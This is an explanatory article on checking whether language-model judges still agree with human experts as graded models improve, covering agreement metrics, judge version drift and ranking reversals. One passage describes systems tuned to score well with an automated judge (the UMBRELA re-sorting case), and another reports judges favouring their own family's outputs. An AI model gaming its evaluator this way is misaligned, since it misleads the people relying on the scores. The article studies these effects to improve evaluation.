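# Checking whether language-model judges still agree with human experts as the models they grade improve

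## What a language-model judge is and what can change after it has been validated

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges for open-ended work such as chat replies, summaries, legal essays or research proposals, where there is no answer key and word overlap with a reference text is a poor measure of quality. People can grade such work, but they are slow, and paying them to grade every output of every new model would be too expensive. Judges are cheap enough to do this, and many leaderboards and product dashboards now rely on their scores.

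People usually trust a judge because of a meta-evaluation, a study that tests an evaluation method against human grades. Researchers collect expert grades (scores or preferences from people qualified in the task) for a batch of outputs, run the judge on the same batch, and report how often the two agree. They tend to do this once, with the models available at the time, but the judge stays in use as the models it grades improve. Evidence that a judge agreed with experts about the chatbots of 2023 doesn't show whether it agrees with them about the systems of late 2026.

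### How a judge works

A judge works from a prompt, which holds instructions, the task that the graded model received, and one or more outputs. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the call as a function. With J for the judge, it is

(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)

T is the type of evaluation, which can be pointwise (one output at a time), pairwise (two outputs against each other) or listwise (a whole list). C is the criteria, often a written rubric. X is the output or outputs being judged, and R is an optional reference, such as a model answer. The judge returns a result Y, which may be a score, a ranking or a preference, and sometimes an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the output.

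Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used pairwise comparisons. They gave each judge a user's request and two responses without the model names, and asked for a brief justification followed by a last line reading A, B or tie. They ran every comparison twice with the responses in opposite order, and recorded a tie whenever the two runs picked different winners. The second run guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that established language-model judging, tested three judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude-v1.

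A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. On ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. That fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had produced separately. Verdicts can also depend on the scoring format. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give output A a 5 and output B a 4 but still fail to pick A when it compares them directly. A meta-evaluation therefore validates a model together with its prompt, its scale and the rule that turns its text into a verdict, and changing any of these makes it, for this purpose, a different judge.

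### The 2023 figure and what it covered

The agreement figure people still quote comes from the same 2023 paper. Its test set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The graders were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts, and they cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 as judge agreed with them on 85% of pairs. The graders agreed with one another on 81%, which is the human baseline for the judge's figure. A second comparison used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and found 87% agreement. People usually summarize these results as over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human preferences, about the same as between two humans.

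Those percentages exclude every pair on which either side declared a tie, and GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. On first-turn questions, this removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the graders. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the graders 66% of the time and the graders agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. GPT-4 still matches the human baseline, but both rates are well below 80%.

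The graded models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model without conversational tuning, to GPT-4, one of the strongest models then available, so many pairs were unevenly matched. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. The 85% figure is an average over one particular mix of easy and hard pairs. It should be lower when the same judge grades a set of closely matched models, and that drop would not indicate a fault in the judge.

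Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call the general problem for search systems "Old Systems". A meta-evaluation on an existing collection shows that the judge recognises the good systems of that era, and researchers then cite it as evidence about future ones. Rerunning the old test with new judges doesn't help much either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 against the MT-Bench expert votes and found raw agreement, excluding ties, of 79% to 85%. The same judges ranged from 65% to 96% on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. The flat MT-Bench figure therefore probably has more to do with the votes, on which humans differ about a fifth of the time, than with a lack of progress in judging over three years.

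### Three things that can change

If a new check finds lower agreement than the original study did, the judge, the outputs or the experts' standard may have changed. Researchers can't tell which from the lower figure alone, but they can find out by having the judge, the experts or both grade the old outputs again.

| What changed | Judge scores the old outputs again | Experts grade the old outputs again | Judge against experts on new outputs |
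|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Scores differ from the stored ones | Grades match the stored ones | Agreement may fall or rise |
| The outputs | Scores match | Grades match | Agreement typically falls |
| The expert standard | Scores match | Grades differ | Agreement may fall, and on the old outputs too |

"Match" here means within the normal noise of repetition, and of course two of the changes can happen at once.

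A judge can change without its user doing anything. Many judges are commercial models accessed through an interface, and the provider can replace the version silently. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) starts from a case where this happens and a product's average score drops. The team can't tell from the dashboard whether the product got worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with stored human grades and having the current judge score them at intervals, since changes to the product can't affect those scores.

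A new version of a judge can change its scores in several ways. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had adjacent versions of three open-weight judges score the same frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. This was mostly a shift of the whole scale, which recalibration can largely correct. A new version can also rank the proposals differently, and then no recalibration of the old scores can reproduce the new ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing a specific rationale for each, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The mean score also moved, but someone checking only the mean would have attributed the change to leniency. Two of the three updates made the judge more lenient, contrary to the common belief the study set out to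 test, that newer judges are stricter.

Upgrading a judge does not reliably make it agree more with people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared each judge with the next along two upgrade paths, Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases, on four datasets. Two of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically robust gain in agreement, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next.

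Replacing one judge with another sometimes does little harm. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, two judges from different companies gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 93% of 9,874 checklist items and ranked the agents almost identically. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, however, the Qwen judge passed an item that the DeepSeek judge failed. Similarly, in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, six judges differed in strictness, which changed the level of the scores but not the order of the systems. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which grades agents on workplace tasks, found that the top and bottom of the ranking were stable but the middle was much less so, and it warns against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. Changing the judge seems to affect absolute scores more readily than rankings. Rankings often change little, but the Mistral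 case is a reason to check them.

The outputs being graded can change while the judge stays the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge loses agreement with the intended human policy because the stream of cases has changed. Li uses the same term for when the judge itself has changed. New models may write in styles absent from the validation set, make subtler mistakes, or come from the judge's own family. A shared family matters because Arena (2026), the company behind the voting site, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

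Developers may also tune a model, deliberately or not, to score well with the judge. Dietz and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with 60 search systems submitted to a 2024 competition. They ranked the systems using labels from UMBRELA, a judge that labels how relevant a retrieved text is, and again using human labels. The two rankings disagreed on about 8% of system pairs. They then used UMBRELA to re-sort each system's results. The systems improved according to the human labels, so a developer could reasonably make this change, but the disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 with human ones. Few real systems include their own judge this directly, and ordinary training on a judge's preferences would probably have a weaker effect.

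Interpreting a drop in a judge's agreement with experts on new outputs still requires knowing how often the experts agree with each other on those outputs. If they also disagree with each other more than before, the comparisons have become closer or harder. But if they agree with each other as much as before, the judge is missing something they can recognise.

The experts' grading can also change. A second study may recruit different graders or give them a revised rubric, and harder tasks may call for other expertise. Even the same graders with the same instructions can change their standards. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners revising their criteria while grading model outputs, and sometimes going back to alter earlier grades, which they called "criteria drift". Some criteria depended on the particular outputs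 being graded, which suggests that a new model generation's outputs could change what experts look for. With nine participants, the study shows that criteria can drift, but not how much grades typically change as a result.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen asked 63 researchers to rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, mixed in with other ideas and without telling them it would return. The two ratings matched only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect repetition). The average rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the confidence interval included zero, so the study is better evidence that experts are noisy than that their standards move in one direction. They had also tuned an idea-selecting system to the first round of ratings. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared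 once they corrected for the change on the repeated idea, though this correction is itself noisy because it relies on a single idea per person. Still, a judge fitted to one round of grades is fitted partly to the random variation in that round.

### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same item again, and valid if its verdicts reflect what experts mean by quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory, where random error reduces consistency (called reliability there) and systematic error reduces validity. Consistency is much easier to measure because it requires no human judgments. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), for example, estimates it by running the judge repeatedly on the same responses with different random seeds.

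A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent but useless, and real judges show milder forms of this problem. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability above 0.95, but their verdicts favoured one position by more than ten percentage points. In Han and Kim's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison in the repeat test, but its agreement with human voters was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

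Asking several judges is also a consistency check, though a broader one. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged the same 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve picked the same response, the human voter agreed with them 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had only one voter, so some of the disagreement must come from voters' whims, but agreement among the judges was clearly no substitute for asking people.

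Validation against human grades is less informative if the judge and the humans were answering different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how later studies used SummEval, a popular set of human-graded summaries. The original annotators assessed five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. In the later studies, judges scored summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and one study used its own definition of fluency. A high correlation under those conditions is encouraging, but it's hard to say what the judge is agreeing with.

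### Single outputs and whole systems

Agreement also has two levels, and it can be high at one and low at the other. Item-level agreement is how often the judge and the expert give the same verdict on the same output or pair of outputs. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches the experts' ranking.

Suppose experts and a judge compare answers from models A and B on ten prompts. The experts prefer A's answer on prompts 1 to 7 and B's on 8 to 10, while the judge prefers B's on prompts 1 to 3 and A's on the rest. Both find that A wins seven to three, so system-level agreement is perfect, though they agree on only four prompts. Now suppose the experts prefer A on six prompts and B on four, and the judge differs only by choosing B on two of the prompts where the experts chose A. Item-level agreement is 80%, but the judge picks the wrong winner.

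Random errors on single items mostly cancel out over many prompts, whereas a consistent preference for one model's style adds up. A judge can therefore be poor at grading individual answers and still be useful for a leaderboard. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which the ranking correlation was perfect while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

It isn't safe to assume the errors will cancel. Han and Kim preregistered the prediction that rankings would hold up despite low item-level agreement, and tested it with five judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. Item-level agreement was low for all five judges, with a median of 0.22 on the chance-corrected scale. The rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) ranged from 0.17 for the worst judge to 0.89 for the best two, with a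 median of 0.67, below the predicted 0.8. The human judgments were single votes from site visitors rather than expert grades, which lowers item-level agreement more than it lowers the rank correlation. The 2023 study also reported close agreement on win rates, but it included models as far apart as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, which are easy to rank correctly.

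## How agreement is measured and why one number misleads

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, lists nine commonly used metrics of agreement between judges and experts, including raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Kendall's tau. When the graded models improve, some of these metrics go up and others go down, even if the judge treats good and bad outputs the same way as before.

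### The main measures

In the simplest setting, the experts pass or fail each output and the judge does the same. Suppose the experts grade 100 outputs from an older model and pass half of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass (50 outputs) | 45 | 5 |
| Experts fail (50 outputs) | 10 | 40 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match, here 85%. It doesn't distinguish between passing a bad output and failing a good one.

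The judge's true positive rate is the share of expert-passed outputs that the judge also passes, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Its true negative rate is the share of expert-failed outputs that the judge also fails, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The two rates can differ widely. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had judges check feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Such a judge would still have high percent agreement with experts on a model whose outputs are mostly valid.

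Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. With A for the observed agreement and C for the chance agreement,

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

C is how often the experts and the judge would agree if each passed the same share of outputs as they do now but chose them at random. Here the experts pass 50% and the judge passes 55%, so C is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

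Pearson correlation measures how strongly the judge's scores and the experts' scores are linearly related, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores. If the experts score three outputs 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every output two points lower than the experts do.

Kendall's tau applies to rankings of whole models. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the judge and the experts put them in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). If there are no ties,

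tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

If a judge ranks five models in the same order as the experts except for swapping two neighbours, the two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs, and Kendall's tau is 0.8. Tau is the same whether the judge swapped the two best models or the two worst, but only the first swap misleads someone who just wants to know which model is best.

### A judge that stays the same while the models improve

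Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, express agreement and bias with three quantities. The graded model's true pass rate, b, is the share of its outputs that experts would pass. The judge's true positive rate is p and its true negative rate is q. Then

agreement = b·p + (1 − b)·q

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)·b

Agreement is an average of p and q, weighted by how many good and bad outputs the graded model produces. Judge bias is the judge's average score for the model minus the experts' average score. Its first term counts the bad outputs the judge passes, which raise the score, and its second counts the good outputs the judge fails, which lower the score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same arithmetic applies to win rates, with b as the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model.

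Now suppose experts would pass 90% of a newer model's outputs. The judge still passes 90% of the good ones and fails 80% of the bad ones.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate, b | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate, p | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True negative rate, q | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Judge bias | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Percent agreement | 0.85 | 0.89 |
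| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement rises because the newer model produces more good outputs, and this judge is better at recognising good outputs than bad ones. Kappa falls because chance agreement has risen even more. The experts now pass 90% of outputs and the judge passes 83%, so random verdicts in those proportions would match 76% of the time. Someone tracking percent agreement would wrongly conclude that the judge had improved, and someone tracking kappa that it had got worse, even though p and q have not changed.

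The bias has changed sign because the newer model's outputs are mostly good, so the judge has fewer bad outputs to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake. At these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true pass rate is two thirds. The judge overstates the pass rate of models below that point and understates it for models above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, whose errors cancel out at 75%.

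The true improvement is 40 points, but the judge reports 28. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain the shrinkage. The judge's pass rate is b·p + (1 − b)(1 − q), which is a straight line in b with slope p + q − 1. So if p and q are the same for both models,

measured difference = (p + q − 1) × true difference

The slope here, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.7, and 0.7 × 40 is 28. For the judges in *Beyond Consensus*, the slope would be below 0.25, so their scores would show less than a quarter of any true gain.

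The judge's rejections are also less reliable for the newer model. Out of 100 outputs from the older model, the judge rejected 45, and the experts would have passed 5 of those. Out of 100 from the newer model, it rejected 17, and the experts would have passed 9. If a developer read the rejected outputs to find out what is wrong with the newer model, more than half would be outputs the experts considered good enough to pass.

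### Why kappa is hard to compare

The fall in kappa in this example illustrates what statisticians call the kappa paradox. When nearly all grades are in one category, the agreement expected by chance approaches the observed agreement, so kappa can be very low even though the graders rarely differ. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of summary form, although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

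Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case in RewardBench, a set of 2,981 response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The standard loading script always puts the better response first, so every correct label is "A" and kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. When they shuffled the order, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

Some researchers therefore drop kappa for skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives to kappa, Gwet's AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For pass-or-fail grades, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half, so it equals 2 × agreement − 1. PABAK avoids the paradox, but it is just percent agreement on another scale. In the example above, it would rise from 0.70 to 0.78 while ordinary kappa fell.

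A gap between percent agreement and kappa can come from how ties are counted as well as from chance correction. Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the 2023 chatbot test, had kappas of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance correction. But they put chance agreement at about a third, because a verdict can be A, B or tie, and at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure excludes and their kappa apparently includes. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% raw agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Anyone comparing two studies should first check that they treated ties the same way.

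### How much bias a given agreement rate allows

In the worked example, the judge's accuracy on good outputs was the same for both models, and so was its accuracy on bad outputs. With a real judge, either accuracy may differ between models, and percent agreement then guarantees very little about the scores. Dorner and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that if agreement is r, the judge's bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction.

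Let f be the share of all outputs that the judge wrongly passes, and g the share that it wrongly fails. The disagreement rate, 1 − r, is f + g, while the bias is f − g. The same agreement rate r can therefore come with a bias of zero if the errors are evenly split, 1 − r if they are all wrong passes, or −(1 − r) if they are all wrong failures.

At 85% agreement, a model's score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Suppose experts would pass 55% of an older model's outputs and 80% of a newer one's, and the judge agrees with them on 85% of outputs for each model. If all the judge's errors on the older model are wrong passes, that model scores 70%. If all its errors on the newer model are wrong failures, that model scores 65%. The older model then ranks higher, although the newer one is 25 points better. In general, agreement of r guarantees the correct order only if the models' expert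 pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by one or two points, and Dorner and colleagues note that guaranteeing their order would take agreement above 99% for every model.

The proposition holds only if the graded model produces enough bad outputs for the judge to pass, or enough good ones for it to fail. The upward bias can reach 1 − r only if b is at most r, and the downward bias only if 1 − b is at most r. A model with a true pass rate of 90% has only 10 bad outputs in 100. At 85% agreement, the judge gets 15 outputs wrong, so even if it passes all 10 bad ones, it must also fail 5 good ones. It can therefore overrate the model by at most 5 points, but it can underrate it by 15. For very strong models, the larger risk is that the judge underrates them.

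This is a worst case, and whether it matters in practice depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by marking models' answers against a judge's answers instead of the official key. Llama-3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, badly scrambled the ranking of the top ten models when used as the judge. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

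In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found something similar with real judges. Thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Some judges with over 90% agreement gave scores more than ten points away from the human ones, presumably because the 90% was an average over the nine models. On any single model, a judge's score can't differ from the human score by more than the rate at which the two disagree. The researchers preferred Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two graders' combined pass rate. Judges with a pi above 0.80 were within about five points of the human scores. But the small model Mistral 7B, with a pi of only 0.66, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. One of the text-matching rules,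 which checked whether the response contained the reference answer, reached 0.99. Both judges made much the same errors for every model, which distorts the scores but not the ranking.

### What can be compared across generations

Percent agreement, kappa and correlation all depend on the share of good outputs, so a change in any of them between model generations doesn't show that the judge's accuracy has changed. Judge bias is worth measuring for each generation, and a correction estimated on older models shouldn't be applied to newer ones, since even its sign can be wrong. Even with the same judge, Kendall's tau and item-level agreement both tend to be lower for models of similar quality than for models of very different quality.

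The true positive and true negative rates are better suited to comparing generations of models. The true positive rate uses only the outputs that the experts passed, and the true negative rate uses only those they failed, so a change in the proportion of good outputs doesn't by itself alter either rate. If either rate differs between generations by more than sampling error, then the judge, the experts' standard or the outputs within each group have changed. For example, the failures may have become subtler. Grading the old outputs again can show which of the three changed.

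Collot and colleagues recommend combining the rates into balanced accuracy, (p + q) / 2, which carries the same information as Youden's J. In one of their cases, experts had labelled 8.3% of 1,000 responses as violations. One judge caught 57% of the violations and had 90% ordinary accuracy. Another caught 76% but had only 85% ordinary accuracy, because it raised more false alarms. The judge that caught more had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked models best 75% of the time, against 68% for ordinary accuracy. But the simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every model, the assumption most in doubt when a new generation of models arrives.

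Reporting p and q separately is safer than reporting only their average, the balanced accuracy. A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 has the same balanced accuracy as one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. But when the model being graded has a true pass rate of 90%, the first judge's estimate of that rate is 7 points too low and the second's is 17.

The rates do have a practical drawback. As models improve, there are fewer bad outputs from which to estimate q. If experts grade 100 outputs and fail 10, a single verdict moves the estimate by ten points. (Correlation remains useful for planning, because, as Dorner and colleagues show, it limits how many expert grades a judge can save.)

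### The human baseline

None of these measures has a natural passing mark, because experts don't fully agree with each other either. The judge's score has to be compared with the human baseline, calculated on the same items in the same way. A kappa of 0.6 would be poor if experts reach 0.9 among themselves, but about as good as can be expected if they also reach 0.6. The baseline applies only to the outputs it was measured on, so it has to be measured again for each generation of models.

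Small differences in the calculation can matter. Thakur and colleagues report a pi of 0.96 for humans, 8 points above the best judge. But they compared each of three human graders with the majority vote of all three, which includes the grader's own vote, while they mostly compared the judges with a single human. When one of three graders dissents on a two-way verdict, that grader disagrees with both of the others, so pairs of graders must have disagreed twice as often as individuals disagreed with the majority. Comparing the humans in pairs would lower their pi to about 0.92 and roughly halve the gap.

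Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a test of judges around the human baseline. Three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers to factual questions against reference answers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801. The study then put 54 judges through two steps:

- **Correlation.** A judge's scores had to have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. 36 judges passed.
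- **Kappa.** The study calculated the judge's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the three. It then compared this average with the humans' agreement in a mixed group of three annotators and the judge. Judges no more than one standard deviation below the humans passed, which left 27.

Of the 27 judges, 23 scored within one standard deviation of the humans. The other four scored above that range, so they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than a single person or miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

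The kappa step is a fair comparison because it measures the judge against individual people, as the baseline does. The study concludes that correlation alone is insufficient. This is true in principle, since a judge that is always too harsh can still correlate perfectly, but the study's results provide little evidence for it. All 27 judges that passed both steps had correlations of 0.826 or higher, and the nine that failed on kappa had correlations of 0.823 or lower. A stricter correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges.

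The cut-off also depends on very little human data. The standard deviation comes from three annotators, and including the judge in the group shifts the point of comparison, so a judge with a kappa of 0.780 counted as almost exactly typical although the humans' own kappa was 0.801. All the answers came from four models of the Llama 3.1 and Mixtral generation, so passing is evidence about grading those models' answers against a reference. It doesn't show how well the same judges would grade open-ended work by later models.

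### When pooled grades flatter the judge

Many studies combine several people's grades into one label, usually the median or the average, and measure how well the judge agrees with it. They then compare that result with how well individual people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favours the judge, because a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than a single person's grades.

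They reanalysed three software-engineering datasets: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 descriptions of code changes (commit messages) with six raters each, and 124 code snippets that nine students had rated for readability. For each dataset, they used the judge that the original study had found best. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for several graders and ordered scales. For a fairer baseline, they compared each human rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores.

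| What raters scored | Judge | Judge with median | Humans with each other | Held-out human with median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Commit messages: explains why | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages: says what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Java summaries: adequate content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

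On two criteria, readability and explaining why, the judge appears to beat the humans in the usual comparison but falls behind in the matched one. The matched gap on readability was not statistically significant, with only 124 snippets. The study also avoided pooling by treating the judge as one more rater and averaging its agreement with each person. Humans were ahead in all nine comparisons across the three datasets, and the confidence interval included zero only for readability.

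Contested items can mislead even with a matched baseline. On summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median at 0.41 to 0.45, while human agreement was close to zero. The researchers had selected these items because the humans disagreed, which guarantees a low human score, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo judges better than people. To check this, they put a human in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which items were contested. That human scored higher than the remaining raters by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. GPT-4-turbo, tested in the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

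Newer judges gave much the same results. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that each combine several judging agents. None of the five beat the original judges on more than four of the nine comparisons, though the tests reused the original studies' prompts, which may have suited the older models better. Only the two multi-agent systems had any overall scores above the matched human figure, and none of those leads was statistically significant. On readability they scored 0.52 and 0.46, against 0.40 for humans. One of them, CodeVisionary, also scored 0.55 on the conciseness of Python summaries, against 0.54 for humans.

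The raters included students and volunteers as well as professionals, and all three tasks concern software, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. But the mismatch can arise in any study that pools its human grades. It also affects comparisons over time, because a median of nine grades varies less than a median of three. If one study has nine experts grade each output and the next has three, the judge's agreement can fall even if the judge, the outputs and the experts' standard stay the same. If researchers keep each expert's grades, they can avoid this by recalculating both the judge's agreement and the human baseline with the same number of graders.

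## What happens when an unchanged judge grades newer and stronger models

In the previous section's worked example, the judge's true positive and true negative rates stayed fixed while the graded model improved. A real judge's rates may change, because a stronger model makes different mistakes and may correctly answer questions that the judge would get wrong. In the worst case, the judge gives better models lower scores.

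### When better models get lower scores

Dorner and colleagues prove this worst case for yes-or-no questions in their Proposition 1. The judge answers every question itself and marks a model's answer correct if the two answers match. If every graded model is strictly better than the judge, meaning that it is right wherever the judge is right, then ranking the models by the judge's scores exactly reverses their true order.

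Suppose there are ten questions, and the judge gets questions 1 to 6 right and 7 to 10 wrong.

| Model | Questions it gets right | True score | Matches where both are right | Matches where both are wrong | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1 to 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 to 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

All three models match the judge on the first six questions. On the other four, a model can only match the judge by making the same mistake, and the better models make fewer mistakes. If a is the judge's own accuracy and b is the model's true score, both as shares of all questions, then

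judge's score = a + (1 − b)

The judge passes every wrong answer, so its true negative rate is zero and it rejects only correct answers. A perfect model would get 6 out of 10, the lowest score possible here.

Dorner and colleagues use MMLU to illustrate how a judge can rank better models below worse ones. Their judge is GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right. They created two fictitious models by correcting enough of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 and 10 points. Graded against GPT-4's answers, the original Claude Sonnet ranked first, the 5-point version second and the 10-point version last.

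The improved versions were strictly better than Claude Sonnet but not necessarily better than GPT-4, so the reversal doesn't need the assumption to hold exactly. Correcting an answer lowers the model's score if GPT-4 made the same mistake and raises it if GPT-4 answered correctly. On the corrected questions, GPT-4 must therefore have made the same mistake more often than it answered correctly.

Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that the assumption roughly holds. Mania and Sra found that the better of two classifiers is mostly right wherever the weaker one is right. The exceptions may explain why Llama-3 70B, as the judge, only scrambled the order of the top ten models on MMLU and did not reverse it.

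### Checking work the judge could not have produced

The proposition also assumes that the judge can only compare an answer with its own. Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone who can multiply can check them. If the judge in the example couldn't solve questions 7 to 10 but could follow a correct argument and spot a faulty one, it would give the three models their true scores of 7, 8 and 9. Dorner and colleagues likewise say that their limit on how many expert grades a judge can save doesn't apply where judging is substantially easier than doing the task.

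Real judges seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges mark answers from three other models and answer the same questions themselves. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges, but a judge's ability to answer a particular question only weakly predicted whether it would correctly mark another model's answer to that question. After controlling for whether the graded answer was right, the researchers found that the correlation between answering and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never reached 0.5.

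This is evidence that judges don't simply compare answers with their own, but not necessarily that they are good at checking answers. All 11 judges passed more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, and a judge that passes nearly everything will pass correct answers whether or not it could have produced them.

The correlation became much stronger when Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference, and was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, judges that could answer more than half of the questions themselves also graded more accurately with this reference. The 2023 MT-Bench study used much the same technique to reduce GPT-4's errors in marking mathematics.

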